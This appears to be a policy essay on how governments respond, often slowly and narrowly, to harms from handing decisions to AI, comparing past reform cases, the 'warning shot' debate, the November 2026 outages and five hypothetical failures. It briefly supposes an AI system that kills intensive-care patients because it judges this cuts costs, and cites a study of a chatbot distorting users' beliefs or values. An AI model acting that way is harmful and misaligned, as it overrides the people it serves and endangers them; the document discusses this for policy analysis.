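If every caseworker at the imaginary benefits agency kept their job but forgot how to decide a claim, the agency's employment figures wouldn't change. Witnesses at the July hearing were more worried about lost skills than about mass unemployment. Justin Heck, of the workers' advocacy group Opportunity@Work, said a company that automates the demanding parts of jobs may be "inadvertently dismantling the pipeline that produces its own future supervisors and managers". A fall in junior hiring is an early sign of this, so payroll data capture part of the problem, but they can't show what the remaining staff have stopped learning.

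Workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. An employee who can't easily leave has less leverage over pay and conditions, so job switching can serve as a rough indicator of bargaining power, although it also falls whenever hiring is slow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, but their figures exclude bonuses and overtime.

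Measuring human influence more broadly is harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest counting the major decisions that AI makes in companies, but a similar count would miss a case like the benefits agency, where a person approved every claim. Labour's share of GDP is already an official statistic and would show whether the economy still depends on people's work. But it also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and it doesn't measure whether officials understand the decisions they sign.

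Researchers have tried one measure that looks at individual conversations. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges in which the model might distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead the person to act against those values, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. Anthropic could repeat the analysis regularly to see whether the rate was rising, but it would reveal little about a loss of skill like the benefits agency's.

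## What the cases share, and which AI failures could lead to structural reform

Job losses reached the policy agenda through payroll statistics, the Post Office convictions through a television drama, and aircraft certification through two crashes. The table compares the main cases and gives the years from the first clear warning to the main official response. No particular harm prompted the EU AI Act, so its count starts with the promise of a law. Redress and limits on a single product or practice do not count as structural reform.

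| Case | Trigger | Years | Venue | Who carried the issue | Structural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | Lawsuit under an existing law | 51 | Environmental agency and a court | Two junior officials and a campaign group | No, limits on one product |
| Smoking, US | Expert report | Over 10 | Congress | Surgeon General and health groups | No, a label |
| Medical error, US | Expert report | 14 | Congress | Institute of Medicine | No, voluntary reporting |
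| Genetic discrimination, US | Election that changed control of the House | 13 | Congress | Louise Slaughter | No, a ban on using one kind of information |
| Embryo research, Britain | Committee report and a threatened ban | 12 | Parliament | Mary Warnock, scientists and patients | Yes, a licensing authority |
| Climate risk in banking, Britain | Report on insurers | 6 | Central bank | Mark Carney | Partly, a named manager is answerable |
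| Greenhouse gases from cars, US | Petition and lawsuit | 10 | Supreme Court and environmental agency | Campaign groups and states | No, emission limits, repealed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | A politician's promise | 5 | EU legislature | European Commission | On paper, with the main duties delayed |
| Robodebt, Australia | Test case | 5 | Federal Court | Legal aid lawyers | Partly, a new appeals tribunal |
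| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Press reports and an inquiry | 6 | Parliament | A lawyer, journalists and two legislators | No, redress and a register |
| Post Office Horizon, Britain | Television drama | 24 | Parliament | Alan Bates and other subpostmasters | No, redress |
| Flash crash, US | The crash | Under 1 | Financial regulator | The regulator | No, trading halts |
| Boeing 737 MAX, US | Second crash | 2 | Congress | Bereaved families and investigators | Yes, conditions on delegation |
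| New antibiotics, US | Projection of deaths | 12 so far | Congress | Sponsors from both parties | No law yet |
| Hugging Face breach, US | The breach | Under 1 so far | Congress | Legislators from both parties | No law yet |
| Job losses from AI, US | Payroll study and layoff counts | Over 1 so far | States and Congress | Unions and some legislators | No, mostly better statistics |

### Patterns and exceptions

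Thirteen of these cases have had their main response. Excluding the two sudden failures, the median time to that response was more than ten years. The hypothetical benefits agency lost its skills in ten years, so a response at the usual pace would come after the last person who could train a caseworker had retired.

Most of the responses did not need a disaster, but only two were clearly structural. One followed two plane crashes, and the other followed no disaster. In both cases, the industry could not carry on as usual until the rules were settled. Boeing could not deliver a grounded plane, and British embryo researchers faced repeated attempts to ban their work, so both had reasons to accept closer supervision. A company that sells software to benefits agencies does not face the same pressure, because it can keep selling while legislators argue.

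Faster reforms seem to be shallower. Regulators, courts and central banks that already had the power to act were usually quicker than legislatures. The American lead rule, for example, came only three years after Congress created the authority for it. But these bodies mostly produced narrow measures, and American agencies later reversed two of them, on climate risk in banking and greenhouse gases from cars. Legislatures produced both of the clearly structural reforms, as well as Australia's new tribunal.

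There are exceptions. The EU passed its AI Act in five years without a disaster or an organised group of victims, though it then postponed the duties that matter most for delegation. The Dutch parliament acted faster than the American courts did on greenhouse gases. In almost every case somebody pressed for reform for years, but this wasn't necessary after the flash crash, because the regulator could see the problem on its own screens and had trading halts to copy.

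### The cases that stalled

Most of these cases are well known because the campaigns eventually succeeded, so it is easy to mistake a feature they share for a cause of their success. If nine out of ten successful campaigns had a persistent leader, but nine out of ten failed campaigns did too, persistence would not explain why some succeeded. This comparison is hard to make because people rarely write histories of failed campaigns.

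The American bill to pay for new antibiotics has a memorable number behind it, a finished text and sponsors from both parties, but it still has not reached a floor vote, so those advantages are evidently not enough. Good official statistics on job losses have likewise not been enough, since they have so far led mainly to laws to collect more statistics. Australia's general framework for automated decisions has also stalled.

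Leaving out unfinished cases also distorts the timing. If Congress passes the antibiotics bill in 2030, the bill will have taken 16 years, so an average of only the finished cases is too low. The most serious omission is harms that nobody has named or measured. A loss of skill across a thousand offices would be one example. No table of known cases can show how often such harms go unnoticed.

### The argument over warning shots

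People who worry about advanced AI use the term "warning shot" for a smaller disaster that persuades governments to prevent a larger one. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think counting on one is a mistake. They argue that an event changes minds only if people already understand the danger well enough to interpret the event and know what to do next.

Their example is an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it judges that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and some families might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have stopped paying attention.

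The Post Office scandal fits this argument well, since officials took the convictions as proof that the computer worked. But people can also come to understand a failure after it happens. Few passengers had heard of the 737 MAX's flight-control software before the first crash, but it was world news after the second, by which time 346 people had died.

Leicht's doubts about job losses as a wake-up call also apply to other AI harms. Leicht thinks near-misses have almost no political effect. As companies get better at preventing small harms, the public may see none until a determined group gets past the safeguards and causes a very large one. Aviation offers some support for this view, because nothing changed after a crew survived the 737 MAX's fault a day before the first crash. But the Hugging Face breach did little direct damage and still helped produce three serious bills.

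Leicht also expects investigators to identify AI's role too late. An AI-enabled cyberattack may look like the work of an unusually capable gang, and legislators would respond by tightening network security. The policy window would close before anyone established what the AI had contributed. He therefore wants policy groups to invest in quickly identifying AI's role in a harm, which seems sensible even if the rest of his argument is wrong.

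His most worrying point for slow harms is that the first big event may fix the terms of the debate. He compares this to the Maginot Line, fortifications France built to stop the kind of attack it had seen in the First World War, which German forces went around in 1940. The second 737 MAX crash shows that a later event can overturn an early explanation. Still, the American debate has so far followed his prediction, since the bills that followed the breach deal mainly with frontier models and sudden catastrophes.

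In 2026, writers on AI safety combined these concerns into eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. The event has to be likely, and it has to happen early enough for governments to respond. It should be sudden, surprise people and make a strong impression. The public has to blame AI for it, whether or not AI was really responsible, and it should turn people against further AI development. A workable policy response should also be ready. The writers applied all the criteria except the last, which depends little on the event, to pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure. They concluded that there may never be a warning shot that works.

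It is easy to overlook that reform requires a backlash. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. A disaster that was supposed to serve as a warning could therefore speed up AI development.

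Nobody has systematically tested this checklist of criteria against past events. An event can meet most of the criteria and still lead to a narrow fix. The flash crash was sudden and alarming, and a remedy was ready, but it was only a trading halt. The 737 MAX reforms went deeper, although much less had been prepared in advance.

### The case for preparing anyway

Preparing for a crisis may be worthwhile even if nobody can rely on one happening. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm, argues that prepared proposals largely determine what a crisis law contains. In 2008 Congress passed a bank rescue within days, and its terms grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. In 2020 a government commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity, nine months before the public learned that hackers had broken into government networks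 through SolarWinds software. Its work shaped a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, and the government carried out about 80% of the recommendations within roughly five years.

These examples support preparation by people inside government more than preparation by campaigners, as gabsherm acknowledges. They are also successes chosen after the fact, so judging how often preparation works would require counting the proposals that were ready for a crisis but never used. Still, a proposal such as the retired caseworker's draft rule takes little effort to prepare compared with the harm of having nothing to offer, and preparing it doesn't require anyone to hope for a disaster.

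### The outages of November 2026

A week of technology failures in November 2026 showed how quickly the cause of an event can come into dispute. On Friday 13 November, radar and radio links became unreliable across 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights in the United States. The government stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 that evening (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights that day (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures within days of the ground stop.

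Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology industry contact, whom he would not name, blamed the outages on AI that writes and repairs code faster than older systems can handle. In the same interview, he called the incidents "all individually unrelated" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had already said that AI did not cause the ground stop. *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that the FAA had introduced an AI tool for planning flight routes days earlier, which encouraged speculation. Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he shared the contact's suspicion and doubted that the companies were being fully candid, but offered no proof.

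The explanations backed by evidence are more ordinary. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, said two types of router were incompatible and had flooded the network with messages. *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that the company that made the new router said it believed the device had worked as the installer configured it. FAA head Bryan Bedford blamed a "bad installation" in testimony to a House panel, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). None of them blamed AI, and they disagreed about who was at fault.

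AI's clearest role in the outages was indirect. The NSA said an internal network had gone offline during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said staff had been patching flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and some systems did not restart properly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI had helped find those flaws. An AI system can therefore contribute to an outage by doing useful work, leaving no AI malfunction to investigate.

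The public noticed the outages but often blamed hackers. In a poll of 1,050 likely voters, Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46% thought the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack and 28% thought they were a coincidence. The government and the companies had said there was no evidence of an attack. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% were worried about major cyberattacks. These results support the campaigners' claim that people interpret an event through a danger they already know.

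Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that the outages had made people realise "how many parts of their lives they've handed over to these systems". Officials focused on equipment instead. Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA to $50 billion, and President Trump said Congress now seemed "very receptive". Spending on equipment is a reasonable response to failing equipment, but it would not have reduced reliance on AI if that had been the cause.

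### Five possible AI failures

The criteria also apply to failures that would involve handing decisions to AI. All five failures below have close precedents, so likelihood does not distinguish them. The grades are judgements. "Early enough" means before most organisations have lost the people who could do the work, and "backlash" means distrust of unsupervised delegation, a weaker condition than opposition to AI development. A response counts as ready only if it is structural and someone has drafted it.

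| Criterion | Market swing | Mass layoffs | Wrongful denials | Provider outage | Unread approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early enough | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Strong impression | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, as a discovery |
| Surprising | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Blamed on AI | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
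| Response ready | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

### Many agents acting alike in a market

Suppose several large investment firms use AI agents built on the same model, and the agents all sell the same bonds within a minute of each other. Prices collapse, then recover by the afternoon. Regulators would struggle to blame anyone, because each sale was defensible, and the investors who lost money would attract little sympathy.

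The event would support a limit on how much of a market may depend on one model, and a duty on named people to answer for the combined effect of their agents. Regulators would more likely adjust their existing trading halts, partly because halts are quick to introduce and do some good. But the firms would remain as dependent on the shared model as before.

### Abrupt layoffs at a large employer

If an insurer dismissed 20,000 claims staff in one morning and named AI as the reason, the dismissals would make headlines, which slow changes in hiring do not. Unions would be ready to respond, and most people can imagine losing a job. The timing would also be fairly good, because the employer could still rehire people who remembered the work.

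The evidence that AI caused the job losses would be weaker than it looked, because companies have their own reasons to blame AI or to keep quiet about it. A structural reform might require employers in essential services to keep enough trained staff to operate without AI, or to get the agreement of workers' representatives before handing a whole function to AI. Severance pay, longer unemployment benefits and retraining are much more likely, because they help the people who lost their jobs and because the budgets and officials to run them already exist.

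### Mass wrongful denials of benefits by an AI agent

An AI agent could cause in weeks the kind of harm that Robodebt caused over years. The benefits agency handles two million claims a year, so if a faulty update made its system refuse three in ten for a month, about 50,000 people would lose payments. They would have letters to show reporters, and the common cause would be easier to see than if the same harm reached households one at a time.

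This failure would support a law that lets a system refuse a claim only with Parliament's express authority and makes the agency suspend the system when too many appeals succeed. Legislators could build on Kate Chaney's bill in Australia, which contains some of the necessary safeguards. However, Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon suggest that the government would pay the victims first and might then lose interest. A modern system would make the narrow response even more tempting, because the supplier could stop the refusals overnight by restoring last month's version, and the minister could then announce that the problem was over.

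### An outage that reveals dependence on an AI provider

If a hospital has relied on software for years to decide which patients to treat first, a three-day failure at its AI provider could leave nobody able to make that decision, even though the doctors are at work and the machines have power. Aviation authorities could ground planes when equipment was unreliable, but a hospital can't delay treating emergencies such as heart attacks until the software works again.

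The failure would come too late for that hospital but perhaps not for others, since organisations adopt AI at different speeds. It would support requiring organisations to be able to run essential services without AI for a set period, and to prove it in regular drills with the software switched off. British rules on operational resilience already require banks to plan for disruption, so part of the legal model exists.

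The competing remedy is a second AI provider. Managers would prefer this because they could add one within months and keep their current staffing, and it would work well if only one provider failed. If the November outages are a guide, the debate would then turn to routers, contracts and funding. To support a structural reform, investigators would have to report separately on why the staff could not cope, while people were still paying attention.

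### Officials who approved AI decisions unread

An auditor could discover from the benefits agency's own records that caseworkers had spent four seconds on each refusal. The harm would have built up over years, but officials and the public would learn of it on the same morning, as they did with the best-known expert reports. The computer's log would be enough to attribute the harm, and the finding would contradict what the agency had told claimants.

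American health insurance offers a similar case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that its software was a simple sorting tool that helped to pay doctors faster. A year later California passed a law under which only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The Cigna report was at most one cause, since the state's medical association sponsored the law and lawsuits against other insurers had also drawn attention to the issue. The law is still a rare example of one that governs who may decide. But Cigna's doctors already had licences, so that requirement alone would not have prevented the rejections ProPublica described.

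Of the five failures, this one has the best chance of leading to structural reform, mainly because a court could invalidate past decisions. If a court held that a refusal nobody had read was not a lawful decision, the agency might have to decide a year's 200,000 refusals again. At two hours each, that would occupy about 270 trained people for a year, and the agency would not have them. The government itself would then need a reform, much as Boeing needed to get its plane flying again. A rule could require that the person who signs a decision has the time and training to reach a different one, and California's privacy regulator has already defined human involvement in similar terms.

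A government in that position would also have easier options than structural reform. It could pass a law declaring the old decisions valid, discipline a few managers and set a minimum time for each file. The minimum would be simple to enforce because the software records how long a file stays open, but a caseworker can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.
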